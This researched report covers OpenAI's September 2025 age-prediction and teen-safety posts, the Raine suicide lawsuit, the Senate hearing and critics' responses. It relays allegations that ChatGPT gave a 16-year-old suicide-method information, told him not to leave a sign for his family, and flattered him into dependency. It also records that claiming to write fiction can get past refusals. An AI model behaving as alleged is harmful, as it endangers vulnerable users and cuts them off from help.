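# OpenAI's September 2025 announcements on age prediction and teen safety

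## The pressure on OpenAI before 16 September 2025

On 16 September 2025 OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, announced in two posts that it was building software to estimate whether a user is under 18, and that users under 18 would get a stricter version of the product. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), while OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) was unsigned. Both were published hours before a US Senate hearing on harm from AI chatbots. The plan matters to adults as well as to families with teenagers, because the software has to estimate the age of hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI said it would treat anyone it was unsure about as a minor.

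### How ChatGPT handled age until then

ChatGPT had a minimum age of 13, and OpenAI's terms of use asked anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. Thirteen is the usual minimum age for online services in the United States. A federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. A company whose service is aimed at the general public has this duty only if it actually knows that a user is under 13, which gives it little reason to check ages closely.

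OpenAI relied on the date of birth that users typed in, which nobody checked. Teenagers who stated at sign-up that they were under 18 automatically got extra safeguards against sensitive content, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). But a 15-year-old who entered a birth date that made them an adult got the adult product. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that 26% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024, double the share of the year before.

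*Age assurance* means any method of establishing a user's age, including taking the user's word for it. *Age prediction* is OpenAI's term for a software estimate of whether an account's owner is under 18, based on how someone uses the account. It is similar to a bartender judging a customer's age from their face and conversation. *Age verification* requires proof, as when the bartender asks for a driving licence. In the system OpenAI later built, the proof is a live selfie or a government ID, which a company called Persona checks.

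Each method has drawbacks. A typed date of birth reveals very little about a person, but anyone can lie about it. Estimating age requires nothing from the user, but it depends on analysing what people do in a service where they discuss private things, and it will sometimes mistake a teenager for an adult or an adult for a teenager. Proof of age is harder to fake, but honest adults have to show their face or a document.

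### The Raine lawsuit

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine, a Californian couple, sued OpenAI and Altman personally over the suicide of their son Adam, who died on 11 April 2025 at age 16.

In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine say that their son Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and history homework. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and anxiety, and in December he disclosed suicidal thoughts. They allege that the chatbot kept him talking when it should have ended the conversation or pressed him to get help, that it supplied information about suicide methods from January 2025, and that its replies pulled him away from his family and encouraged him to hide his intentions from them.

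They also allege that OpenAI had the means to notice. Fortune (2025) reported the suit's claim that the company's own systems classified 377 messages as self-harm content. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI had technology it used to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to apply it to conversations about self-harm.

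Legally, the Raines' case is mostly about a defective product. Four of their seven claims allege faulty design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability (which does not require proof of carelessness) and negligence. The other three are unfair business practices, wrongful death, and a "survival" action, which lets an estate pursue a claim the dead person could have brought. The product is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The Raines argue that OpenAI designed it to foster dependency through its memory of personal details, human-sounding manner and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree), and that Altman rushed the launch past safety testing to beat competitors.

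Besides damages, the family wants a court order requiring OpenAI to verify the ages of ChatGPT users, refuse inquiries about self-harm methods and warn users about psychological dependency, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025). The family had therefore formally demanded age verification three weeks before OpenAI announced age prediction, which is less intrusive. But most of the alleged failures have little to do with age. A chatbot that behaved as the Raines describe would also have been dangerous to a vulnerable adult, and knowing that a user is 16 helps only if ChatGPT behaves better with 16-year-olds.

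OpenAI first responded in comments to Fortune, offering its sympathies and saying that it was reviewing the filing. It answered in court on 25 November 2025. The company called the death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

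OpenAI objected the same day, in its public statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the complaint had quoted selectively from the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

The number of referrals does not settle much. The Raines acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources, which they call perfunctory, before it went on answering. Both sides can be right about the referrals and still disagree about what caused the death, which a jury would have to decide.

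The Raine case is not close to a jury decision. Other families and users sued in the following months, and on 3 February 2026 a judge joined the case to eleven others. *Order Re* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court's ruling on a petition for coordination, cleared the way for a single judge to handle similar cases from several Californian counties. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until that judge's appointment, though the lawyers still had to keep discussing evidence already requested.

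By July 2026 there were about two dozen suits. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years. Judge Ethan Schulman then appointed four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represents the Raines, announced that three more suits had reached the same court in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. As of early December 2026, the Raine case appears to be still in this preparatory stage, with no reported settlement, trial date or ruling on responsibility.

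### OpenAI's first promises

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August, the day the Raines sued. The post does not name Adam. The company said it had planned to write after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to share more immediately.

In the most important passage, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might point to a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that broke the company's rules. The software that blocks dangerous content also sometimes underrated how serious a message was. The Raines describe a similar pattern, although OpenAI did not connect the two.

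OpenAI also said that its human reviewers could refer cases to law enforcement if they involved an imminent threat to other people. It was not referring self-harm cases at that time, to respect users' privacy, but it changed this position for minors three weeks later.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, set out a programme of work for the next 120 days, to the end of December. OpenAI said it aimed to launch "as many of these improvements as possible this year", so it did not commit to finishing the whole list in that time. A council of outside experts on well-being and a network of more than 250 physicians would advise on the changes, while OpenAI remained accountable for the decisions. The only firm date was for parental controls, the settings a parent can use after linking accounts with a teenager, which were due within a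 month.

The table lists the main promises bearing on teenagers and users in crisis, with the post in which each first appeared.

| Promise | First made | Timing given |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger guardrails for teenagers on sensitive content and risky behaviour | 26 August | Already in progress |
| Parental controls in general | 26 August | "Soon"; on 2 September, within a month |
| One-click access to emergency services | 26 August | None |
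| A trusted emergency contact whom a teenager could name, with parental oversight | 26 August | None; OpenAI was "exploring" it |
| Linking a parent's account with that of a teenager aged 13 or over | 2 September | Within a month |
| Parental control over teen-specific rules for ChatGPT's answers, with the rules on by default | 2 September | Within a month |
| A parent's power to switch off features such as memory and chat history | 2 September | Within a month |
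| A notice to the parent when the system detects acute distress | 2 September | Within a month |
| Sending some sensitive conversations to a slower "reasoning" model, which OpenAI's tests showed follows safety rules more consistently | 2 September | "Soon" |

In its August post, OpenAI wrote about extra protections for users it *knew* to be under 18, and in its September post, about controls for parents who link accounts by email invitation. Neither post included a plan to estimate or check anyone's age, so the measures could do little for a teenager who had entered a false date of birth and whose parents did not know about the account. OpenAI aimed to address that gap with age prediction, which it announced two weeks after the September post.

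### State and federal pressure

On 25 August, the day before the Raines sued, 44 state attorneys general sent a joint letter to OpenAI and other leading AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies accountable for harm to children.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more leverage over OpenAI than most other state attorneys general because he was reviewing its plan to restructure. OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. On 5 September, Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, who was also reviewing the plan, wrote to OpenAI about the safety of its products, especially for children. They cited the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both after long use of ChatGPT, and concluded that whatever safeguards existed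 had not worked. They asked what precautions the company was taking and how it governed them.

A letter of this kind carries no penalty, but this one came from two officials who could obstruct a reorganisation that OpenAI badly wanted. That probably gave it more immediate weight than a lawsuit that might take years. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight attorneys general, none from California or Delaware, filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026.

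On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions: OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Instagram (which Meta owns), Snap, xAI and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. The commission used section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it compel answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, how they make money from users' engagement, what they tell parents, and how they enforce their own age limits. At that time, OpenAI's answer about age limits would have had to start with the date of birth that users typed in.

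The Senate hearing arose from concerns about other chatbots as well as ChatGPT. In mid-August, Reuters reported that internal guidelines at Meta had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into Meta the next day. He chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, which then called a hearing for Tuesday 16 September on the harm done by AI chatbots. The witnesses included several parents, among them Matthew Raine.

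## What the two posts promised

Altman organized his post around three principles that he said were in conflict: privacy, freedom and the protection of teenagers. He discussed them in that order, although protection comes first for users under 18. In the unsigned post, OpenAI explained how it would sort users by age and what parents would be able to control.

### Privacy, freedom and protection

Altman argued that people tell ChatGPT things they might otherwise tell a doctor or a lawyer. Conversations with those professionals are privileged, so courts generally cannot force anyone to disclose them. He wanted the same protection for conversations with AI and said that OpenAI was pressing policymakers for it. The company was also developing security features to keep users' data private even from its own employees, with some exceptions. Automated systems would look for serious misuse, and people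 might review the most serious cases, such as a threat to someone's life, a plan to harm others or a massive cyberattack.

No such privilege existed for chatbots. In May 2025, a federal court had ordered OpenAI to keep users' conversations, including deleted ones, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*. Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech, told Quartz that privilege might make sense where a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a doctor or lawyer, but that treating every exchange like a psychiatric session was a very different proposal. The law was still unsettled in spring 2026. CDF Labor Law's *Are AI Chats Privileged?* (2026) contrasted two courts. One suggested that ChatGPT history could qualify for the protection given to material prepared for a lawsuit, while a New York federal court refused any protection to a defendant's conversations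 with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

The privilege Altman was asking for would protect users' conversations from courts and governments, but OpenAI could still analyse them. Age prediction depends on analysing how people use the product, so his plan meant somewhat less privacy from OpenAI.

Altman wrote that people should be free to use ChatGPT as they want "within very broad bounds of safety". OpenAI's internal slogan was "Treat our adult users like adults". He gave two examples and returned to both when setting out the rules for teenagers.

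| Subject | ChatGPT's default | When an adult asks | When a teenager asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flirtatious talk | Not much of it | ChatGPT should provide it | ChatGPT should refuse |
| Suicide | No instructions | ChatGPT should help with a fictional story that depicts a suicide | No discussion of suicide or self-harm, even for creative writing |

An adult can change ChatGPT's answer by asking for something specific or explaining why they want it, but a teenager cannot. This matters in the fiction example because ChatGPT cannot check whether someone who claims to be writing a story really is.

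Altman had discussed this problem six days earlier on the American commentator Tucker Carlson's show. In the transcript that The Singju Post (2025) published, he acknowledged that users could sometimes get an answer ChatGPT would otherwise refuse by claiming to be writing fiction or doing medical research. He thought it reasonable to remove that option for minors, and maybe also for users "in fragile mental places more generally". His post removed it only for minors, so an adult in crisis who claimed to be writing a story would still come under the adult rule. Altman did not say how much detail such a story could contain.

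Read literally, the rule for teenagers would stop ChatGPT from discussing suicide with a 15-year-old who was asking for help. OpenAI probably did not intend that, since it had written in August that it trained ChatGPT to respond to such users with empathy and direct them to professional help. It used more careful wording in December, when it added principles for teenagers to its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) calls for "extra care" on self-harm and says ChatGPT should urge a teenager at imminent risk to contact emergency services.

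"We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens," Altman wrote, because the technology was new and powerful and minors needed significant protection. This ranking applies only to teenagers, but it affects adults too, because OpenAI must work out which users are teenagers before it can apply different rules to them. Altman conceded that ID checks compromise adults' privacy but called them "a worthy tradeoff". 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quoted him on X saying he did not expect everyone to agree. He wrote that he had talked to experts, but he did not name them or give evidence that the benefit to teenagers would outweigh the drawbacks for everyone else.

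### How ChatGPT would sort its users

The two posts together describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Software estimates, from how someone uses ChatGPT, whether that person is under 18.
2. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT automatically applies the stricter rules, which also block graphic sexual content.
3. If the software is not confident, or has incomplete information, ChatGPT applies the same stricter rules.
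4. An adult who ends up with the stricter version can prove their age and get the adult version back.

The software can make two kinds of error. It can treat a teenager as an adult (a *missed minor*), or it can put an adult in the under-18 experience (a *misplaced adult*). The first error can harm the teenager and their family, and in the worst case it can lead to a death. A misplaced adult loses some features and has to provide proof of age to get them back, which is annoying and intrusive but usually reversible.

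A simple formula for weighing these errors shows what OpenAI's rule implies, though OpenAI did not publish one itself. Suppose the software estimates a probability *p* that a user is under 18. Let *M* be the harm from treating a minor as an adult and *A* the harm from treating an adult as a minor. The adult version has an expected harm of *p* × *M* and the stricter version has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *A*, so the stricter version is better whenever *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *M*). If both errors are equally bad, this threshold is 50%. If missing a minor is nine times as bad, it falls to 10%, and ChatGPT should apply the stricter rules even to someone who is almost 90% likely to be an adult.

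Defaulting to the under-18 experience sets that threshold low. This protects more teenagers, but adults the software couldn't confidently classify would have to prove their age, because a typed date of birth would no longer be enough. At ChatGPT's scale, even very good software would affect many people, since 1% of every 100 million adults is a million people. Some of them will have no suitable document, or will not want to show one to a technology company, so the error will be harder for them to reverse.

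Altman promised that OpenAI would contact the parents of suicidal users under 18, and if necessary the authorities. Neither he nor OpenAI explained what would happen if a 30-year-old wrongly classified as a minor told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts.

Defaulting to the stricter version only helps when the software recognises that it is unsure. A 16-year-old whom it confidently classifies as an adult still gets the adult version. The phrase "incomplete information" could also cover many accounts, since a new user has no history to analyse. Read literally, the policy would start every new user on the stricter version, but OpenAI did not say whether it intended this. Edwards (2025), in *ChatGPT may soon require ID verification from adults, CEO says*, pointed out that OpenAI had not addressed existing users either, or people who use its models through other companies' software.

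Age is easier to predict for an account with a long history. The software developer Manton Reece (2025) reported the same day, in *OpenAI policy for teens*, that he had asked ChatGPT to guess his age from its memory of their past conversations. It answered late 40s to early 50s, and he was about to turn 50. But that memory included his long programming career and his family projects. OpenAI's software would have to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, who may be in the same class at school and asking for help with the same homework.

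The plan also had only two categories, under 18 and over, so a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old would get the same rules. Neither Altman nor OpenAI said what would happen if an account seemed to belong to a child below the minimum age.

### The parental controls

OpenAI wrote that, until age prediction was ready, parental controls would be "the most reliable way" for families to manage a teenager's use. It listed five controls and promised them by the end of September. Four had already appeared in its 2 September announcement, two of them in different wording.

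| Control | First announced | What changed on 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| Linking a parent's account with that of a teenager aged 13 or over | 2 September | Nothing |
| Influence over how ChatGPT answers the teenager | 2 September | Parents would "help guide" the answers, where they had been going to "control" them; OpenAI no longer mentioned that the teenage rules would be on by default |
| Switching off features such as memory and chat history | 2 September | Nothing |
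| Distress alerts to the parent | 2 September | OpenAI added that it might involve law enforcement if it could not reach a parent |
| Blackout hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT | 16 September | **New** |

Blackout hours limit when a teenager can use ChatGPT, while the other measures mostly concern what it writes to them. Reece welcomed the blackout hours and compared them with a New York law that would ban night-time notifications to children, since games, social media and now AI could keep teenagers up late.

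All five controls depend on the teenager's cooperation. When the controls arrived on 29 September, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explained that the teenager has to accept an invitation from the parent. The teenager can also unlink the accounts later, although the parent then gets a notice.

### Where the posts differ

Altman promised that if any user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI "will attempt to contact" the parents and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. The unsigned post was more cautious. In it, OpenAI listed the alert to parents among the parental controls, which work only through linked accounts, and wrote that it "may involve law enforcement" if it could not reach a parent in a rare emergency.

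It is hard to see how Altman's promise could work for a parent who has no linked account. Even if age prediction correctly estimated that a user was under 18, OpenAI would not learn from it who the user's parents are or how to phone them. The company did not mention any other way of collecting parents' details. If Altman meant what he wrote, OpenAI would never be able to reach these parents, and in an emergency it would go straight to the authorities, whom he had presented as the fallback. The police would also need to know where the teenager was, and neither Altman nor OpenAI explained how they would find out.

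If the narrower version was the real policy, a distress alert would reach only families who had already linked their accounts. OpenAI's later documents support this reading for parents. According to its help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, alerts go to the linked parent, and each teenager can link with only one parent at a time. It is unclear how many families this covers. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published in August 2026 by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises families on technology, lists this as an open question.

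OpenAI's position on police involvement had changed quickly. On 26 August it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement. On 10 September Altman told Carlson that it would be "very reasonable" to call the authorities about young people whose parents OpenAI could not reach, but that this was not yet the company's final position. On 16 September he wrote that OpenAI would do so, while his colleagues wrote the same day that it might. "Might" was probably more accurate, since at the end of the month OpenAI was still working out the process and the circumstances in which it would contact emergency services.

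The posts also differ on proof of age. Altman wrote that OpenAI might ask for an ID "in some cases or countries". In the unsigned post, OpenAI promised adults "ways to prove their age", without mentioning ID. The difference is partly tone, but the phrases can also describe different situations. Under the unsigned post, an adult who wants the full product back volunteers proof. Under Altman's, OpenAI could request ID even from people whose age the software had never flagged as uncertain, for example because a country's law required it. Parker (2025), in *ChatGPT for teens is coming. Here’s what to know*, noted that day that OpenAI did not elaborate on the methods.

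### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI gave no launch date for age prediction. It wrote that it was "building toward a long-term system" and set a deadline only for the parental controls. Parker seems to have applied that deadline to age prediction as well, reporting that an update later that month would help ChatGPT identify users under 18. On 27 October, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) still found no indication of when the system would arrive or how it would work. In mid-December, OpenAI announced that it was in the early stages of a rollout.

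The company also did not say what the software would look at, beyond Altman's phrase "how people use ChatGPT". Edwards assumed that it would have to rely on the text of conversations alone, but OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page from 2026, also lists the times of day when someone uses the product and how long the account has existed. Recording when someone logs in is much less intrusive than analysing what they write, so without knowing which signals the software would use, adults could not judge how much privacy Altman was asking them to give up.

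The posts also set no accuracy target. OpenAI admitted that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age", but it did not say how often it would accept a mistake. A useful target would need one error rate for minors classified as adults and another for adults classified as minors, because any given system can reduce one error by making more of the other. It would also need to reflect real use. Edwards cited a 2024 Georgia Tech study in which researchers detected underage users from their writing with 96% accuracy, but the subjects were cooperative and the researchers already knew their ages. Accuracy fell to 54% when they tried to identify specific age groups.

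Finally, OpenAI gave adults a way to correct a wrong age estimate but gave teenagers no way to contest a decision. J (2025) raised this problem two weeks later in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*. A 16-year-old whom the software has correctly identified as under 18 might still object to OpenAI analysing private conversations to estimate their age, or to a distress alert sent to a parent for no good reason. Someone who has just turned 18 and has no ID might struggle to show that the teen rules should no longer apply. OpenAI now provides an email address for people who object to how it uses their data for age prediction.

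## The Senate hearing and the reactions to the posts

OpenAI's two posts were online about five hours before the hearing began. Fox Business' *OpenAI announces measures to protect teens using ChatGPT* (2025) quotes both, and a German financial site republished that story with a timestamp of 15:33, or 9:33 a.m. in Washington. The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism had scheduled the hearing for 2:30 p.m. The session ran from 2:47 to 4:29, according to the official record, Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

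### The hearing

Five witnesses testified under oath. Three were parents, but only Matthew Raine's case concerned ChatGPT. Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Florida, and a mother from Texas who testified as Jane Doe had both sued Character Technologies over its Character.AI chatbots. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14, and Doe's son was in residential treatment after harming himself. The other two were Robbie Torney, who ran AI programmes at Common Sense Media, and Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology strategy and integration at the American Psychological Association.

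Doe's account was awkward for any company about to offer parental controls. She said that she and her husband had set such controls and screen-time limits, and that their son had no social media accounts, but he still spent months on an app rated for ages 12 and over. After she sued, she said, the app's maker forced the case into private arbitration, arguing that a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15 capped its liability at $100.

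No AI company testified. Hawley said he had invited representatives of "the companies" and had directly asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to come or send someone. He did not say whether he had invited OpenAI. Lima-Strong (2025), in *US Senate Hearing On ‘Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots’*, reported that executives from Meta and other companies had declined, but did not name OpenAI.

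Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT’s youth safeguards must be robust, easy to set up*, wrote that Altman was in Washington that Tuesday for the hearing. The official record does not support this. Altman was not a witness and took no part in the hearing, and Hawley and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, both challenged absent executives to come and defend their products. Altman was at a state banquet at Windsor Castle the next evening, according to Fox Business' *Rupert Murdoch joins US business leaders at Trump's UK state dinner* (2025), though he could still have been in Washington on the Tuesday.

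Near the end of the hearing, Hawley held up documents and said Altman's post "just coincidentally came out this morning". He then asked Raine about a conversation in which Adam told ChatGPT he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions where his family would find it and stop him. ChatGPT had told him not to leave it. "Had it answered differently, I believe Adam would be here today," Raine said. Hawley concluded that the companies could not be trusted and that only juries would make them change.

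The distress alerts that OpenAI had promised that morning were meant for almost exactly this situation. An alert could have reached the parents regardless of what the chatbot wrote to their son. But they would have had to link their account to his beforehand, and Raine testified that he and his wife had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool whose dangers "were not on our radar whatsoever".

### What the witnesses wanted

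The table lists the witnesses' main demands alongside the promises OpenAI made the same day. The demands come from the witnesses' opening statements and their answers to senators.

| Witness | Main demands | OpenAI's position on 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | A guarantee that ChatGPT is safe, or the withdrawal of GPT-4o; no talk of suicide or self-harm with minors; safer behaviour towards young adults too | No discussion of suicide or self-harm with under-18s; no new protection for adults |
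| Garcia | Age verification that keeps under-18s off chatbots; release of the companies' own research | Age prediction, with ChatGPT still open to users from 13 |
| Doe | Safety testing and outside certification before release; access to the courts instead of arbitration | No commitment on either |
| Torney | Robust age assurance; no AI companions for minors; legal liability; mandatory safety testing | Age prediction and no flirtatious talk with minors; no commitment on the rest |
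| Prinstein | Frequent reminders that AI is not human; no chatbots posing as therapists; no use or sale of children's data | Existing reminders to take breaks; parents able to switch off memory and chat history |

Raine's demand about minors was the one OpenAI came closest to meeting. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that ChatGPT should "at minimum" not engage with a minor on suicide or self-harm at all. But he said parental controls did not address the wider problem, because he did not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way it had talked to his son. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for the family, made the same point to Olson, arguing that ChatGPT should never give anyone instructions for suicide. That position conflicts with OpenAI's plan mainly because Altman made an exception for adults writing fiction.

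Raine thought OpenAI could fix this if it wanted to, since ChatGPT already shut down conversations on some politically sensitive topics. That is a fair argument for refusing to give instructions for suicide, but a weaker one for refusing to discuss suicide at all, because a flat refusal could send a lonely teenager to a worse part of the internet. Vaishnavi J, a former head of youth policy at Meta who now advises companies on youth safety, wrote that teenagers in her firm's tests treated the tone of a refusal as a sign of whether a system was worth confiding in.

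Garcia's demand was incompatible with OpenAI's plan, because she wanted age checks to keep minors out and OpenAI wanted to use them to let minors stay under different rules. Ten months later, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) defended that choice, comparing a ban to asking an earlier generation to stay off the internet until 18. It reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. A ban would therefore take something useful away from many teenagers, but the figure does not show that they are safe, because the same teenager can use ChatGPT for chemistry homework and for talking about despair, as Adam Raine did.

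Torney said Common Sense Media's polling had found that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, but only 37% of parents knew that their children were using AI. Parents who don't know their child has an account won't link their own to it, and even those who do know often don't use parental controls. Olson cited a 2025 study by the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, which found that only about 47% of parents used parental controls on smartphones and that many of the others found them hard to set up. These numbers support OpenAI's decision to work on age prediction, which needs no action from parents, but suggest that the controls it was offering in the meantime would miss many families.

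Prinstein's demands partly conflicted. He told Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, that other countries used "age defaults" to give young people a different experience from adults, and he regretted that the United States did not. OpenAI was proposing something similar. But Prinstein also wanted companies to stop using children's data, which age prediction relies on. A law could allow that use and forbid others, such as advertising, though neither Prinstein nor OpenAI discussed such a rule that day.

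### How critics received the posts

Fairplay, a US nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, published the harshest response on the day of the hearing. Its statement called the announcement "a cynical attempt to undermine" the hearing and stall regulation (Fairplay, 2025). Josh Golin, the group's executive director, argued that labelling a product as a teen version does not make it safe, and that OpenAI should not aim ChatGPT at minors until it has been proved safe for them.

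Golin also objected that OpenAI was still relying on parents and had not mentioned limits on data collection or on ChatGPT's human-like features. The objection about parents is only partly right, since age prediction would not depend on them once it existed. OpenAI promised no general limit on the data it collected from teenagers.

The point about human-like features was stronger. OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep ChatGPT warm and personal. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that OpenAI had changed its new model, GPT-5, in August 2025 after users complained that it seemed emotionless. OpenAI did not announce limits on how human ChatGPT could seem to teenagers until August 2026, according to Common Sense Media.

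Olson called the plan "a step forward" that partly addressed ChatGPT's effects on mental health. She accepted ID checks for adults if they kept a vulnerable child from harm. She had practical doubts about whether the limits would be hard for teenagers to evade and the controls easy for parents to use. She asked OpenAI how serious a case must be before it contacted the police, whether people would read the transcripts, and how it would find the right local force. A spokeswoman said the company would share more details when the parental controls launched.

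J praised OpenAI for being open about the conflict between safety and privacy, but thought it had accepted the conflict too readily. She listed methods that could reduce it. For example, a cryptographic proof can show that a person is over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth, and software can estimate age on the user's own device, so that the underlying data never leaves it. OpenAI had not mentioned either method. J's trade gives her an interest in companies adopting such methods, but she is right that a company can learn that someone is an adult without identifying them.

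She also worried about how much would depend on the software. She argued that many other services use age prediction to back up checks such as app-store age limits or credit cards, whereas for ChatGPT it would be the first line of defence. This is truer of ChatGPT's website than of its phone apps, which people download from app stores. In either case, a 13-year-old might face no other check if the software mistook them for an adult. J asked what level of accuracy would be good enough.

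Privacy critics objected to the method itself. 404 Media described the measures as stricter and more invasive than the parental controls OpenAI had announced earlier that month. It also said OpenAI had been loosening ChatGPT's restrictions under competition from "uncensored" models and political pressure against content moderation. By its account, age checks let OpenAI tighten the rules for teenagers without tightening them for everyone.

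The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, made the fullest civil-liberties case against age checks a few months later, though it was writing about laws rather than ChatGPT. *Age Verification Harms Users of All Ages* (2026) argues that every method of determining age has serious problems with privacy, accuracy or security, and that these systems raise the risk of identity theft. The group calls them surveillance systems because they have to examine adults as well as children. Much of this argument also applies to OpenAI's plan.

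But the alternatives also have drawbacks. Relying on typed birth dates would still let teenagers enter a false one. If OpenAI applied the teenage rules to everyone, it would not need to estimate anyone's age, but adults would lose the freedoms that Altman wanted to protect. Raine and Jain were asking for a narrower version of this, with firm limits on suicide content for all ages. Those limits would protect adults in crisis and any teenager whom the software mistook for an adult, but they would also block some legitimate fiction and research.

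### Did OpenAI time the posts for the hearing?

OpenAI had no obvious product reason to publish on 16 September. Age prediction had no launch date, and the parental controls, most of them already announced, were almost two weeks away. OpenAI almost certainly knew about the hearing, which was public knowledge and included a witness who was suing the company. *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach,’ parents testify* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes Golin as saying that splashy announcements just before damaging hearings were "a fairly common tactic" which Meta used "all the time". Meta's habits are weak evidence about OpenAI, but they make it reasonable to suspect that OpenAI timed its posts around the hearing.

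The hearing explains the timing of the posts better than their contents. OpenAI had promised parental controls in August, and Altman had discussed calling the authorities about suicidal teenagers on Carlson's show six days earlier. OpenAI also faced other pressure. CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users* noted that the announcement came days after the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry. Hawley had already said in a speech that "we should think seriously about age verification for chatbots and agents", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI announces special ChatGPT for teenagers ahead of Senate hearing*. These events could explain why OpenAI made an announcement in September, but not why it chose the morning of the hearing.

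OpenAI does not appear to have answered the charge publicly. It did not immediately respond to a CBS News request for comment on the announcement. It came closest to an explanation in the unsigned post, where it wrote that it had spent the previous two weeks expanding its conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers.

OpenAI therefore probably chose the date with the hearing in mind. Fairplay's claim that OpenAI wanted to undermine the hearing and stall legislation is much less certain, because a company that expects public criticism might choose the same timing just to respond first. If OpenAI did hope to undermine the hearing, it had little success, since Hawley used Altman's post as an exhibit.

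Politicians and companies both save announcements for days when reporters are paying attention, and a later case makes the timing of OpenAI's posts look less unusual. On 13 May 2026, OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill by Blackburn and Blumenthal that would impose a duty of care towards children on online platforms. The endorsement became public hours before Blackburn was to chair a Senate hearing on recent jury verdicts against social media companies. This time the senators announced it themselves, in *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). The timing suited them, and nobody could easily call it an attack on their hearing.

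The endorsement is also some evidence against the idea that OpenAI simply wants to block regulation. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said that "we should treat kids as kids", echoing Altman's slogan about adults. But OpenAI may have given up little by supporting this bill. At the 2025 hearing, Blumenthal talked about adding chatbot measures to the bill or passing them separately, which suggests that the existing text was mainly about social media. Endorsing a bill that made AI companies easier to sue would have been better evidence of OpenAI's intentions.

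### What Congress did next

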